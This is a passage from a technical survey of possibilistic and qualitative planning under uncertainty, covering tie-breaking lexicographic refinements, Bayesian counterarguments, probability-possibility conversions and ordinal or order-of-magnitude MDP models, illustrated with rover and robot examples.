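The saving depends on how much is hidden. With ten hidden possibilities instead of two, the same grid has about 78 million combinations of position and belief. *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams* (Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues, 2014) reduces this number further for tasks whose hidden part consists of separate facts. Its example is a rover that must find out which rocks on a grid are worth sampling. Eight rocks, each good or bad, have 256 combinations, and with five levels the number of possible beliefs about them has 179 digits.

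However, the rocks are independent, and each sensor reading concerns only one rock. The level of a combination is the minimum of the levels for the individual rocks, so the rover can keep a separate belief about each rock. With 9 beliefs per rock, there are $9^8$ joint beliefs, or about 43 million, for each position of the rover.

More generally, on a five-level scale each additional yes-or-no fact multiplies the size of the problem by two if the agent can see the fact and by nine if it cannot. This holds only if no hidden fact influences another and every hidden fact has its own observation. If a single reading depended on the quality of two rocks, the rover would have to keep a joint belief about both.

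## Ties between unequal policies and how to break them

A possibilistic criterion on a five-level scale can take only five values, so it sorts all policies into at most five groups. With twenty states and four actions, there are about a trillion policies, so at least one group must contain more than 200 billion. Dubois and Fargier, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, concede that qualitative criteria can fail to distinguish between options because the scale is so coarse. These ties matter because the criteria tie some policies even when one is clearly better than the other.

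### The drowning effect

Suppose two states are both fully possible. Act $f$ leads to level $\tfrac14$ in one state and to level 1, the best on the scale, in the other, while act $g$ leads to $\tfrac14$ in both. The pessimistic criterion gives both acts the value $\tfrac14$, their shared worst outcome, even though $f$ is never worse than $g$ and is much better in one state. This is called the drowning effect, and it occurs because min and max depend on one decisive outcome, so differences elsewhere don't affect the value.

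The tie violates two principles that expected utility satisfies. The first is strict dominance, or Pareto efficiency, which ranks one act above another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state that the agent considers possible. The second is Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that the preference between two acts should not depend on states where they have the same outcome. If the shared outcome were 1 instead of $\tfrac14$, $f$ would be worth 1 and $g$ still $\tfrac14$, so the criterion would prefer $f$ instead of ranking them equally.

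A cautious agent cares about what it can guarantee, and both acts guarantee $\tfrac14$, but this does not justify indifference, because $f$ is never worse than $g$ and sometimes better. The optimistic criterion would break the tie here, but not in general. If there were a third fully possible state in which both acts led to level 1, they would tie under both criteria.

One mediocre state near the start of a plan can make two policies tie even if one leads to better states later. Ben Amor and colleagues give the example of a start-up owner who is rich but unknown, a state with level 0.5. Being rich and famous has level 0.7, and being poor and unknown has level 0.3. If the owner saves money, they will most plausibly stay as they are, but poverty has possibility 0.2. If they advertise, they certainly become famous, and at worst return to being rich and unknown a step later. Advertising is clearly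 better, yet over two steps both policies are worth 0.5 under either criterion. Because every state's level counts here, later success cannot raise a policy's value above the level of the starting state.

If a rover starts in sand at level $\tfrac14$ and no other state is worse, all of its policies have a pessimistic value of $\tfrac14$. A planner that works backwards still finds the best action for each later state, but the action it chooses in the sand is arbitrary.

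### Comparing the next worst outcome

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, proposed a remedy for single decisions, which they developed in a longer article in 2005. When the worst outcomes tie, the agent goes on to compare the next worst, and so on until it finds a difference. This comparison is called leximin. Write $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots$ for the levels of one act sorted from worst to best, and $y_{(1)}\le y_{(2)}\le\dots$ for those of another. Then

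$$x\succ_{\text{leximin}}y\iff \text{for some }k,\quad x_{(i)}=y_{(i)}\text{ for all }i<k\ \text{ and }\ x_{(k)}>y_{(k)}.$$

The sorted levels of $f$ are $(\tfrac14,1)$ and those of $g$ are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The worst levels tie, so the comparison moves to the next levels, 1 and $\tfrac14$, and $f$ is preferred. Leximax, which refines the optimistic criterion, compares levels from the best down. It also chooses $f$, because the best levels, 1 and $\tfrac14$, already differ.

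When states differ in plausibility, each state gives an act a pair of levels. For the pessimistic criterion, the pair is the implausibility $n(\pi)$ and the preference level $\mu$. The ordinary formula keeps only the higher of the two, while the refined rule keeps both, with the higher one first, and compares the acts' pairs from worst to best. For the optimistic criterion, the pair is $\pi$ and $\mu$, with the lower one first, and the comparison runs from best to worst.

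*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out that any genuine maximin rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, whereas lexicographic orderings satisfy it. The refinements keep every strict preference of the original criterion, so they can only break ties. The pessimistic rover strictly preferred the twenty ledges to the road, so the refined rover still takes the ledges.

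The refinement breaks the rover's tie at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ in favor of the road, but for a reason that would persuade few operators. On the ledge, a fall gives the pair $(\tfrac12,0)$ and arriving on time gives $(1,0)$. On the road, arriving late gives $(\tfrac12,0)$ and arriving on time gives $(1,\tfrac34)$. The worst pairs tie, and the road wins on the next comparison because arriving on time by road would be surprising. This preference follows from the uncertainty aversion axiom.

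### Why the refinements are expected utilities

Fargier and Sabbadin proved that making the possibilistic criteria efficient leads back to expected utility, with probabilities and utilities of a special, widely spaced kind. A small calculation shows why. Give each level a penalty:

| Level | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the two states are equally probable, the expected penalty is 50 for $f$ and 100 for $g$, so an agent that minimises the expected penalty chooses $f$. The total penalties are 100 and 200. In each total, the hundreds digit is the number of outcomes at $\tfrac14$, the tens digit the number at $\tfrac12$, and so on. Comparing the totals digit by digit from the left therefore means comparing the numbers of worst outcomes, then of next worst, and so on, which is leximin. These penalties work for up to nine equally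 possible states, because nine outcomes at $\tfrac12$ have a total penalty of 90, less than the 100 for one outcome at $\tfrac14$. With more states, the penalties have to be further apart.

States of unequal plausibility also need widely spaced probabilities. *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012) therefore places lexicographic orderings where probability and possibility theory meet.

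The theorem weakens the claim that possibility theory offers a rival standard of rational choice, because a planner that breaks the possibilistic criteria's ties in this way ranks acts as some expected-utility maximiser would. Someone who wants a true alternative to expected utility therefore has to argue that the ties are justified, which is hard to do for acts like $f$ and $g$.

The claim that possibilistic planners need less information holds up better. An operator never has to choose the penalties, because a spacing of 1,000 gives the same ranking as a spacing of 10, so Fargier and Perny's complaint that averages depend on arbitrary utilities does not apply. But the wide spacing is itself a strong judgement. If an option has level $\tfrac34$ in nine equally possible states, the agent must refuse to let one of them drop to $\tfrac12$ even if the other eight would rise to 1. An operator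 who would accept that exchange needs to specify more than the order of the levels.

### Comparing whole policies

The refinement cannot be extended to plans simply by computing the overall possibility of each final outcome under a policy and comparing the results as if they were single acts. At the fork, where fog had possibility $\tfrac14$, this method does not break the tie between the sensible policy and the reckless one of taking the ledge even in fog.

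A fall has an overall possibility of $\tfrac14$ under both policies, because the ledge may fail in clear weather and a second way of falling does not raise the maximum. Only the sensible policy makes a late arrival possible, so the refined comparison ranks the reckless policy higher.

In 2016, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, traced this type of failure to the step that merges trajectories, with an example in which merging hides a real advantage. Their solution is to compare the full lists of trajectories. In the pessimistic version, each trajectory becomes a line that contains the implausibility of every step and the preference level of the final outcome. The planner sorts each line from high to low and then sorts the lines from worst to best. At the fork this gives:

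| Trajectories, worst first | Road in fog | Ledge in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4, 0, 0 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 3/4, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 3/4, 0 |

The policies first differ in the second row, where arriving late by road in fog is better than falling from the ledge in fog, so the sensible policy ranks higher.

Ben Amor and colleagues prove that this ordering is strictly monotonic, so a better continuation always makes the whole policy better, which the ordinary criteria don't guarantee. The planner can therefore still work backwards, starting with a one-number matrix for each final outcome. For each earlier action, it adds the step's level to every line of the successors' matrices, stacks the matrices and sorts the result. It then keeps the best action's matrix. The top left number always equals the ordinary possibilistic value.

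*Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* had proposed a different refinement, based on Giang and Shenoy's pairs of levels. Ben Amor and colleagues object that this refinement merges similar trajectories of the same policy, so some differences between policies are still hidden.

Their own rule has trouble with lists of different lengths. If the shorter list ties with the beginning of the longer one, the shorter list wins because it expresses less uncertainty. At the jammed door, a single push may open the door or fail, and both outcomes are fully possible. Waiting has one trajectory, in which the door stays shut. The failed push ties with waiting, so waiting wins with the shorter list. The ordinary pessimistic criterion was indifferent between pushing and waiting, but under the refined rule the robot strictly prefers never to push. If the planner instead listed the result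 of waiting twice, once for the case where a push would have worked and once for the case where it would have failed, pushing would win.

This also limits the link with expected utility. Ben Amor and colleagues extend Fargier and Sabbadin's theorem to decision trees by replacing each level with a number and rescaling the numbers at each chance event to sum to 1. In the door example, rescaling gives a push an even chance of success, so expected utility favours pushing, contrary to the rule about short lists. The theorem for single decisions avoids this problem because all acts face the same states with the same probabilities.

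### Matrices that grow and how to cut them

If each action has $b$ possible results, a policy can have $b^h$ trajectories over $h$ steps, each with its own line in the matrix. This is tolerable in a decision tree, which already lists every history. An MDP is much more compact, so the matrices can be exponentially larger than the problem. In the MDP version that includes every state's level, a line has $2h+1$ entries. With two results per action and 25 steps, the matrix for a single state can have 33.5 million lines of 51 numbers each.

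In *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (2018), Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues keep only the $l$ most important lines, which are the worst for a pessimist and the best for an optimist. The resulting policy is still optimal under the ordinary criterion, and a larger $l$ breaks more ties.

The companion paper on stationary MDPs also cuts each line to its first $c$ entries. Ben Amor and colleagues prove there that cutting after every step gives the same result as cutting once at the end, because the final matrix contains at most $l$ lines from any one successor. With $l=c=1$, the method is ordinary possibilistic planning. Adding columns, unlike adding lines, can reverse a preference, because a difference late in the top line then takes precedence over one in the line below.

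Some of the growth seems avoidable without cutting anything, because only the sorted lines matter and many of them are identical. A five-level scale allows at most 341,055 different sorted lines of 51 entries, about 1% of 33.5 million, so a planner could store each distinct line once with a count.

For tasks without a fixed end, Ben Amor and colleagues give two algorithms that use the cut matrices. Lexicographic value iteration updates every state's matrix until none changes. Lexicographic policy iteration starts with an arbitrary policy, computes its matrices, switches each state to the action that looks best given those matrices, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that both algorithms always finish, and that beyond some finite matrix size the ranking of policies no longer changes, though that size is not known in advance.

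Drowning can still occur in an endless task. Suppose one policy alternates between states at levels $\tfrac14$ and 1, and another between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$. Sorted from the lowest level up, both lines begin with infinitely many $\tfrac14$s, so all $c$ columns contain $\tfrac14$ and the policies tie. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest as future work that a trajectory could record each repeated transition only once, which would separate these two policies.

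The pessimistic version for MDPs in which every state's level counts has a more basic fault. It can reverse a strict preference of the ordinary criterion, although Ben Amor and colleagues state that the two agree wherever the ordinary criterion has a strict preference. For example, a rover at level $\tfrac12$ can either stay where it is for two steps or drive through a perfect spot at level 1 into a pit at level 0, and both outcomes are certain. The ordinary pessimistic values are $\tfrac12$ for staying and 0 for driving. The refined rule sorts the levels and implausibilities along each trajectory from high to low, which gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$ for staying and $(1,\tfrac12,0,0,0)$ for driving, so it prefers driving. Giving each stage of a trajectory its own line would avoid this. The optimistic version does not have the problem, and neither does the pessimistic one when only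 the destination counts.

### What the experiments found

The experiments measure how often a method that needs less computation finds a policy that is also optimal under the full lexicographic comparison. All of them use random problems in which each action has two possible results, one with possibility 1 and the other with a possibility drawn at random from the scale.

Ben Amor and colleagues generated 100 decision trees for each horizon from two to seven steps, using a ten-level scale. At most 82% of the policies that the ordinary criteria returned were lexicographically optimal, and this share fell as the horizon grew. The lexicographic planner took about three seconds at most, even on trees with 5,461 decision nodes.

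They also tried the equivalent expected utility with widely spaced numbers. It ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than the matrix comparison, but fewer than 80% of its policies were lexicographically optimal. They blame rounding, which is easy to believe. A trajectory of $h$ steps multiplies $h$ possibilities and one preference level, and up to $b^h$ trajectories may compete with it. If $\phi$ turns levels into numbers, any level $\alpha$ above a level $\alpha'$ must therefore satisfy roughly

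$$\phi(\alpha)^{h+1}>b^h\,\phi(\alpha').$$

With two steps, the values 1, 0.2, 0.001, $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-31}$ would work for a five-level scale. With seven steps and ten levels, the value for the fifth level from the top is already about $10^{-1257}$. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-324}$ to zero, so the six lowest levels would all become zero. Rescaling the values to probabilities may cause further disagreement, as it does in the jammed-door example.

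In finite-horizon MDPs with 20 states per stage and four actions, at most 60% of the policies chosen by the ordinary optimistic criterion were lexicographically optimal. Keeping 100 lines raised the share to about 80%, and it never fell below 70%. With 20 lines, planning took at most 0.6 seconds.

The stationary experiments used 25 states, four actions, five levels and up to 25 steps. Keeping 200 lines and 200 columns gave the full lexicographic solution in about 90% of cases, and the share was still at least 70% at 25 steps. With 40 of each, planning took less than a second. Ben Amor and colleagues also compared their two algorithms for endless tasks on problems of this size:

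| Lines and columns kept | Policy iteration, rounds | Policy iteration, seconds | Value iteration, rounds | Value iteration, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 6.75 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 0.042 | 9.25 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 0.064 | 16.11 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.091 | 20.2 | 0.100 |

Policy iteration needed at most about half as many rounds, but it was only slightly faster because each round includes a full evaluation of the current policy.

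These figures show that ties are common in random problems and that cut matrices break most of them with little computation. Nobody ran the policies in a world with real frequencies, so the figures don't show whether an agent does better by following the refined policy. All the success rates for MDPs are for the optimistic criterion, but most of the examples that motivate possibilistic planning, such as the rover on the ledge, involve caution.

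### Ties when the state is hidden

No lexicographic refinement seems to exist for Sabbadin's possibilistic POMDPs. Ben Amor and colleagues plan to extend their work to endless tasks and to learning from simulated trajectories, but not to hidden states. The closest work is *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, in which an agent has several reward functions in a fixed order of priority. It still uses probabilities and expected values, and it applies lexicographic comparison to objectives instead of outcomes.

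A planner could apply lexicographic value iteration to the belief MDP, which is itself a possibilistic MDP. This would break some ties between sequences of beliefs, but the preference level of each belief would still be a pessimistic value. If an agent cannot tell which of two states it is in, and their levels are $\tfrac14$ and 1, its belief has level $\tfrac14$, the same as if both states had level $\tfrac14$. The problem with comparing $f$ and $g$ therefore also arises within a single belief.

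Removing these ties as well would probably require a different kind of belief. The possibilistic update keeps only the most plausible way of reaching each state, and this merging of trajectories made the reckless policy look good at the fork. To avoid the merging, an agent would have to remember every hidden trajectory consistent with its observations. That record would grow with each step, so the planner would lose the finite set of beliefs that makes exact solutions possible.

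## What each approach must be told

Lexicographic refinements break ties without new input from the operator. Possibilistic planning therefore still needs less information than a probabilistic POMDP, which is the main argument for it.

Possibilistic planning saves effort because its inputs are coarser, not because there are fewer of them. For a problem with ten states, four actions and five observations, a probabilistic planner needs 570 numbers: 360 independent transition probabilities, 160 observation probabilities, 40 rewards, 9 numbers for the starting belief and a discount factor. A possibilistic planner needs 620: 400 transition levels, 200 observation levels, 10 preference levels and 10 levels for the starting belief. But each possibilistic input has only five possible values, so the engineer never has to decide whether a wheel slips 3% or 5% of the time. How much this helps depends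 on what an engineer without data would otherwise have written down.

### A small probability with no data behind it

A robot entering a room for the first time knows that exits are nearly always in a wall, but this room's exit might be a staircase in the middle of the floor. A robot that uses probabilities has to give the staircase some positive probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. No past experience indicates how small that probability should be. Drougard and colleagues argue that the choice has no rational basis but greatly changes the policy.

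The size of the change depends on the robot's sensors. Suppose the robot searches the walls until the exit is more likely to be in the floor. If each search misses an exit in the wall with probability 0.1, independently of the others, every fruitless search multiplies the odds that the exit is in the floor by ten. If each search misses half the time, the odds double.

| Starting probability of the staircase | Searches before trying the floor, 10% misses | Searches before trying the floor, 50% misses |
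|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 20 |

When two engineers disagree by a factor of ten thousand, the number of searches their robots make differs by four with good sensors and by thirteen with poor ones. A difference of thirteen could exhaust a battery.

The possibilistic robot needs a level for the staircase too, and its policy can depend on that level even more abruptly. Suppose the engineer gives the staircase $\tfrac14$ and a missed exit $\tfrac12$. After a fruitless search of the walls, the level for the walls is the lower of 1 and $\tfrac12$, and the level for the floor is the lower of $\tfrac14$ and 1. The walls still have the higher level, so they return to 1 and the floor stays at $\tfrac14$. Every later search ends the same way, so the robot never tries the floor. If the engineer had given a missed exit $\tfrac14$ as well, one search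 would have left the walls and floor equally possible, and if the engineer had ruled out a miss, one search would have made the robot certain that the exit was in the floor.

Drougard and colleagues make a stronger case about sensors. A robot that recognises objects with a camera relies on image-processing software so complex that engineers can hardly derive the probabilities of its outputs, though they can often say which outputs are more reliable. Good observations eventually correct a bad starting belief but not a bad observation model, because the robot uses that model to interpret them.

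### The Bayesian reply

A subjectivist answers that the staircase's probability is a betting rate, so it need not be based on a frequency. Bruno de Finetti defined an agent's probability for an event as the price at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if the event happens. Suppose the robot would pay 60 cents for a ticket on "wall" and 60 cents for a ticket on "floor". A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for 1.20 euros and pay out 1 euro wherever the exit is, so the robot is certain to lose 20 cents. Only prices that obey the laws of probability protect the robot from such guaranteed losses.

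The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells at a single price. An agent that buys at 20 cents, sells at 70 and declines any price in between is also safe. In the numerical version of possibility theory, necessity can serve as the buying price and possibility as the selling price. A totally ignorant agent would then buy only for nothing and sell only for the full euro, so it would never bet.

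A planner cannot decline to act, however, which gives the Bayesian a stronger argument. Wald proved that, in finite problems, every policy is optimal for some prior unless another policy, or a random mixture of policies, does at least as well in every state and better in some. With the good sensors above, a robot that tries the floor after exactly three fruitless searches behaves as if it had given the staircase a probability between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This suggests that a designer who declines to name a prior has in effect still chosen one, though it does not make any particular prior reasonable.

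An engineer using the Bayesian approach can check how much the choice of prior matters by planning again with several priors, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. If every plausible prior leads to the same policy, the arbitrary choice does no harm. If the policies differ, the engineer knows which number to investigate, or can use a robust method that plans for a whole set of models.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, raise a different objection, that a single distribution cannot express ignorance. The probability of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the deck is standard, but a deck of unknown make-up may lack the card or contain several. They argue that Bayesian inference can give similar answers after weak evidence and after none, and that a prior chosen without data can bias learning for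 a long time. They also claim, wrongly, that Jeffreys' prior changes when a statistician rewrites the problem in other parameters, a defect Harold Jeffreys designed it to avoid. The paper proposes generalising Bayesian methods to sets of probabilities and similar measures rather than abandoning them.

Bayesians can represent this kind of ignorance by keeping a distribution over models. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, measures an agent's ignorance by the amount of disagreement within its belief about the model's parameters. Suppose two robots at the jammed door both expect the next push to work with probability 0.8. One bases this on the equivalent of 80 successes in 100 pushes and the other on 4 in 5. If the push fails, the first robot lowers its estimate to 0.79 and the second to 0.67, because their beliefs about the parameters differed even though their estimates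 were the same. This approach requires another prior, over the parameters, and a good deal of computation in large problems.

### Plausibility and preference without a common scale

Possibilistic planners also need an arbitrary input. The commensurability assumption requires someone to compare how implausible a fall is with how acceptable a late arrival is, and an operator may reasonably say that the two cannot be compared.

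In 2002 Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier, Patrice Perny and Henri Prade worked out what remains of decision theory without the assumption. They kept a finite version of Savage's setting and required ordinal invariance, meaning that the preference between two acts depends only on which act has the better outcome in each state, not on how much better it is. The natural rule is then likely dominance, by which an agent prefers $f$ to $g$ if the event that $f$ turns out better is more plausible than the event that $g$ does.

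If plausibility means probability, this rule can go round in circles. Suppose three kinds of weather are equally probable and the rover has three routes:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | On time | Late | Fall |
| Route B | Fall | On time | Late |
| Route C | Late | Fall | On time |

Route B beats A in rain and fog, C beats B in clear weather and fog, and A beats C in clear weather and rain. Each of these preferences holds with probability two thirds, and together they form a cycle, so the rover has no best route. Majority voting can produce the same cycle, with each kind of weather corresponding to one voter.

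Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade showed that an agent whose strict preferences are transitive must compare events by their most plausible states, as possibility theory does. This removes the cycle in the example, but the result is not very useful because the three kinds of weather are now equally possible and all three routes tie.

The two-route example shows the opposite fault. The ledge is better if it holds and the road is slow, which has possibility 1. The road is better if the ledge gives way, which has possibility $\lambda$. The rover therefore takes the ledge whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, even at $\tfrac34$, no matter how bad a fall would be. At $\lambda=1$ it has no preference. The four researchers concluded that such rules are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident.

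Unlike the pessimistic criterion, the rule obeys the sure-thing principle and never ties two acts when one is at least as good everywhere and better in some possible state. But a cautious agent must let a bad outcome count even when it is not the most plausible one, and this requires a judgement about how bad an outcome must be to matter at a given level of plausibility. With expected utility, the operator supplies that judgement by saying which gamble is as good as a late arrival. The possibilistic criteria require a coarser version of the same comparison.

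### Converting probabilities into possibilities and back

An engineer may have crossing records for the ledge but only an opinion about the road. To use both in one model, the engineer has to convert probabilities into degrees of possibility, or the reverse. The conversion treats degrees of possibility as bounds on probabilities, so they must be real numbers between 0 and 1.

Baaj and Marquis (2026), in *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data*, describe a method that Dubois and Prade introduced in 1983. It requires every event's probability to lie between its necessity and its possibility, and it keeps the outcomes in the same order. An outcome with probability $p_i$ receives the possibility

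$$\pi_i=\sum_j \min(p_j,p_i).$$

On the ledge, arriving on time has possibility $0.95+0.05=1$ and a fall has possibility $0.05+0.05=0.10$. From these degrees, we can conclude only that the probability of a fall is between 0 and 10%.

To go back, the engineer lists the outcomes from the most to the least possible, sets $\pi_{n+1}=0$ after the last one, and calculates

$$p_i=\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{\pi_j-\pi_{j+1}}{j}.$$

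A fall then has probability $0.10/2=0.05$ and arriving on time has $0.90+0.05=0.95$, which are the original figures.

A second method gives tighter bounds. *Π-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) compares the two on a neural network that reads handwritten digits and gives one digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The 1983 method gives each of those nine a possibility of 0.10. The second method adds up the probabilities from each digit to the end of the list, so the first of the nine gets 0.09, the next 0.08, and so on down to 0.01. The nine digits get different degrees of possibility because of their order in the list, even though they are equally probable. Giving tied outcomes the same degree would avoid this.

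Baaj and Marquis prefer the first method when possibilities must also be converted back to probabilities, because the second has no general inverse. Subtracting neighbouring degrees recovers the probabilities if the degrees were derived from probabilities. But for the degrees 1, 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which makes the second outcome more probable than the first.

Both methods lose more when the degrees have to fit a short scale. On the scale $L$, the nearest label to 0.10 is 0, which rules out a fall, and the next one up is $\tfrac14$. The conversion also fails over several steps. On the route with twenty ledges, each fall has a converted possibility of 0.10, so taking the maximum gives a possibility of 0.10 for at least one fall, although the probability is 64%. Combining converted steps with min and max therefore does not guarantee that the possibility is an upper bound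 on the probability.

The reverse conversion, from possibilities to probabilities, has to add information that the possibility distribution does not contain. If the robot gives the north wall possibility 1, the east wall $\tfrac34$ and the staircase $\tfrac14$, and we read these labels as numbers, the formula yields probabilities of about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. If all the places have possibility 1, the formula spreads the probability evenly among them. This turns the robot's ignorance into a uniform prior, which again depends on how somebody listed the places.

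The result also depends on the labels. If "quite surprising" is labelled 0.25, a fall and an on-time arrival by road each get a probability of 12.5%, and the road is better, at 73.75 to the ledge's 62.5. If the engineer labels the same level 0.1, both probabilities are 5%, and the ledge is better, at 85 to 71.5. Both labellings put the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either.

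### Ordinal rewards with known probabilities

Some models avoid conversion by treating only the uncertainty or only the rewards as ordinal. Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, observes that experiments can supply transition probabilities, but rewards are hard to set unless they measure something physical such as money or time. If there are only two reward values, any two numbers in the right order lead to the same policies, but with three or more, the choice of intermediate values can change the policies.

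Weng therefore ranks the rewards without giving them values. The planner counts how often a policy is expected to yield each reward, with later rewards counting for less. In an endless task these discounted counts add up to the same total for every policy, so the planner can treat them as proportions and compare policies by their distributions of rewards.

Policies can be compared by the probability that each does at least as well as an independent draw from a chosen reference distribution. With the road as the reference, a fall scores 0, a late arrival 0.9 and an on-time arrival 1, so the ledge scores 0.95 and the road 0.91. Rescaling the rewards of 100, 70 and −200 to run from 0 to 1 gives the same expected utilities, because it also puts a late arrival at 0.9. If the reference is a certain late arrival, the ledge still scores 0.95 but the road scores 1.

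As Weng acknowledges, a reference distribution amounts to a set of numerical rewards, so the difficulty moves from choosing the numbers to choosing the reference. But the reference gives the numbers a meaning that an operator can discuss. For example, evenly spaced rewards correspond to a reference in which every reward is equally probable.

Weng's other criterion is a quantile of the reward, such as the median. It is value at risk applied to ranked rewards, so it needs neither numerical rewards nor commensurability. The ledge's median outcome is an on-time arrival and the road's is a late one, so the rover takes the ledge. If the quantile level is exactly 5%, the ledge's quantile could be either a fall or an on-time arrival, and the operator has to specify which to use.

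Weng proves that for any given starting state some stationary policy is optimal for a quantile, but that policy may not be optimal for other starting states. Suppose there are three rewards, from worst to best $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. One policy yields $r_1$ with probability 48% and $r_3$ with probability 52%. Another yields $r_1$ with probability 38% and $r_2$ with probability 62%. The first has the higher median, $r_3$ against $r_2$. Now suppose the agent reaches this choice only half the time and otherwise gets $r_1$ with probability 60% and $r_2$ with probability 40%. The median becomes $r_1$ for the first policy and $r_2$ for the second, so the preference reverses. An agent that replans when it reaches the choice therefore abandons its original plan, much like an agent that optimises the CVaR of the total reward.

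### Orders of magnitude

Engineers who cannot give a probability can sometimes say whether an event is unlikely or very unlikely. Spohn's ranks express this distinction, but the criterion that adds ranks of surprise and utility sends the rover along the ledge however plausible a fall is. In *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, first presented in 2002, Bonet and Pearl (2013) identify a related weakness in planning over many steps. Adding quantities of the same order does not change their order, so value iteration on the ranks themselves cannot distinguish between policies.

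Bonet and Pearl translate each rank into a probability written as a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, an unspecified and very small positive number. Value iteration then uses ordinary addition and multiplication, and one value counts as higher than another if it is higher for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. They extend the polynomials to infinite series so that they can prove convergence with the same contraction argument used for discounted planning.

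If both a fall on the ledge and an on-time arrival by road have rank 1, their probability is $\varepsilon$, and the usual rewards give

$$\text{ledge}=100-300\varepsilon,\qquad \text{road}=70+30\varepsilon.$$

The planner chooses the ledge. A route with twenty such ledges is worth about $100-6000\varepsilon$, so the planner prefers one ledge to twenty, a preference the pessimistic criterion does not give. The planner still prefers twenty ledges to the road, because the total chance of a fall over any fixed number of ledges shrinks with $\varepsilon$. The operator can make the rover cautious by raising the loss from a fall by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$. If that loss is $200/\varepsilon$, the ledge is worth $-100-100\varepsilon$ and the planner chooses the road.

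Ranks can be translated into polynomials in more than one way. Bonet and Pearl choose a translation that gives equal probabilities to outcomes of equal rank. In their example, two outcomes have rank 0, two have rank 1 and one has rank 5. Each outcome of rank 0 receives $(1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^5)/2$, each of rank 1 receives $(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^5)/2$, and the last receives $2\varepsilon^5$. This equal split within ranks makes the planner depend again on how finely someone divided up the outcomes.

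### Possibilistic beliefs with probabilistic dynamics

In 2015, Drougard and colleagues designed a hybrid for problems where reliable frequencies are available for the dynamics but not for the starting state. It represents the agent's belief as a possibility distribution on a finite scale and models everything that happens in the world with ordinary probabilities.

To evaluate an action, the planner first converts the current belief into probabilities with the reverse formula above. Drougard and colleagues choose that formula because it gives the centre of gravity of all the distributions within the belief's bounds. The planner then uses the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities to calculate the probability of each observation. Each observation leads to a new belief through the possibilistic update, and the probability of a new belief is the total probability of the observations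 that lead to it. The result is an ordinary MDP whose states are possibilistic beliefs, and any MDP solver can maximise its expected discounted reward.

Each belief also needs a reward. Drougard and colleagues use a Choquet integral with the necessity measure, which for levels $l_1=1>l_2>\dots>0$ becomes

$$r(\beta,a)=\sum_{i}(l_i-l_{i+1})\ \min_{s:\,\beta(s)\ge l_i} r(s,a).$$

The formula divides the belief into layers by possibility level. The top layer contains only the entirely possible states, and each lower layer adds less plausible ones. The integral is the average of each layer's worst reward, weighted by the gaps between levels. If a probability measure replaced the necessity measure, the integral would be the ordinary expected reward.

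Suppose the rover thinks that the ledge is solid (level 1) but that a crack is possible (level $\tfrac12$), and that crossing yields 100 on a solid ledge and −200 on a cracked one. The worst reward is 100 in the layers above $\tfrac12$ and −200 in the others. Each group has a total weight of $\tfrac12$, so crossing is worth −50. The converted probabilities, 0.75 for solid and 0.25 for cracked, would give an average of 25. In total ignorance, crossing is worth −200. The agent is therefore pessimistic about what it does not know and risk-neutral when it knows the probabilities.

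With real-valued rewards, the operator does not have to compare plausibility with preference, which Drougard and colleagues present as an advantage over purely possibilistic planners. The operator must instead judge how far apart the plausibility levels are, because the gaps can now change the plan. If the engineer labels the level of a crack 0.2 instead of $\tfrac12$, crossing is worth 40. A rover that could stay put for a reward of 0 would therefore cross with the label 0.2 but stay with $\tfrac12$.

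Except for a probabilistic starting belief, the hybrid also needs everything that a POMDP needs, including transition and observation probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A totally ignorant agent still predicts its next observation with a uniform distribution, which the possibilistic belief was meant to avoid. The uniform distribution does less harm here, because the agent uses it for one prediction at a time and never stores it in its belief.

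The number of beliefs is still exponential in the number of states, so the method depends on problems with a convenient structure. For the rock-sampling rover with four locations, three rocks, two yes-or-no battery variables and a five-level scale, Drougard and colleagues' encoding needs 36 yes-or-no variables, compared with 1,189 for a direct translation.

### Learning levels from data

An agent that can try actions itself does not need an engineer's estimates. Sabbadin's *Towards possibilistic reinforcement learning algorithms* (2001) proposed methods for tasks where rewards are qualitative or where the worst reward along the way counts instead of the sum. The methods are indirect, meaning the agent learns a possibilistic model of the problem while solving the problem by dynamic programming.

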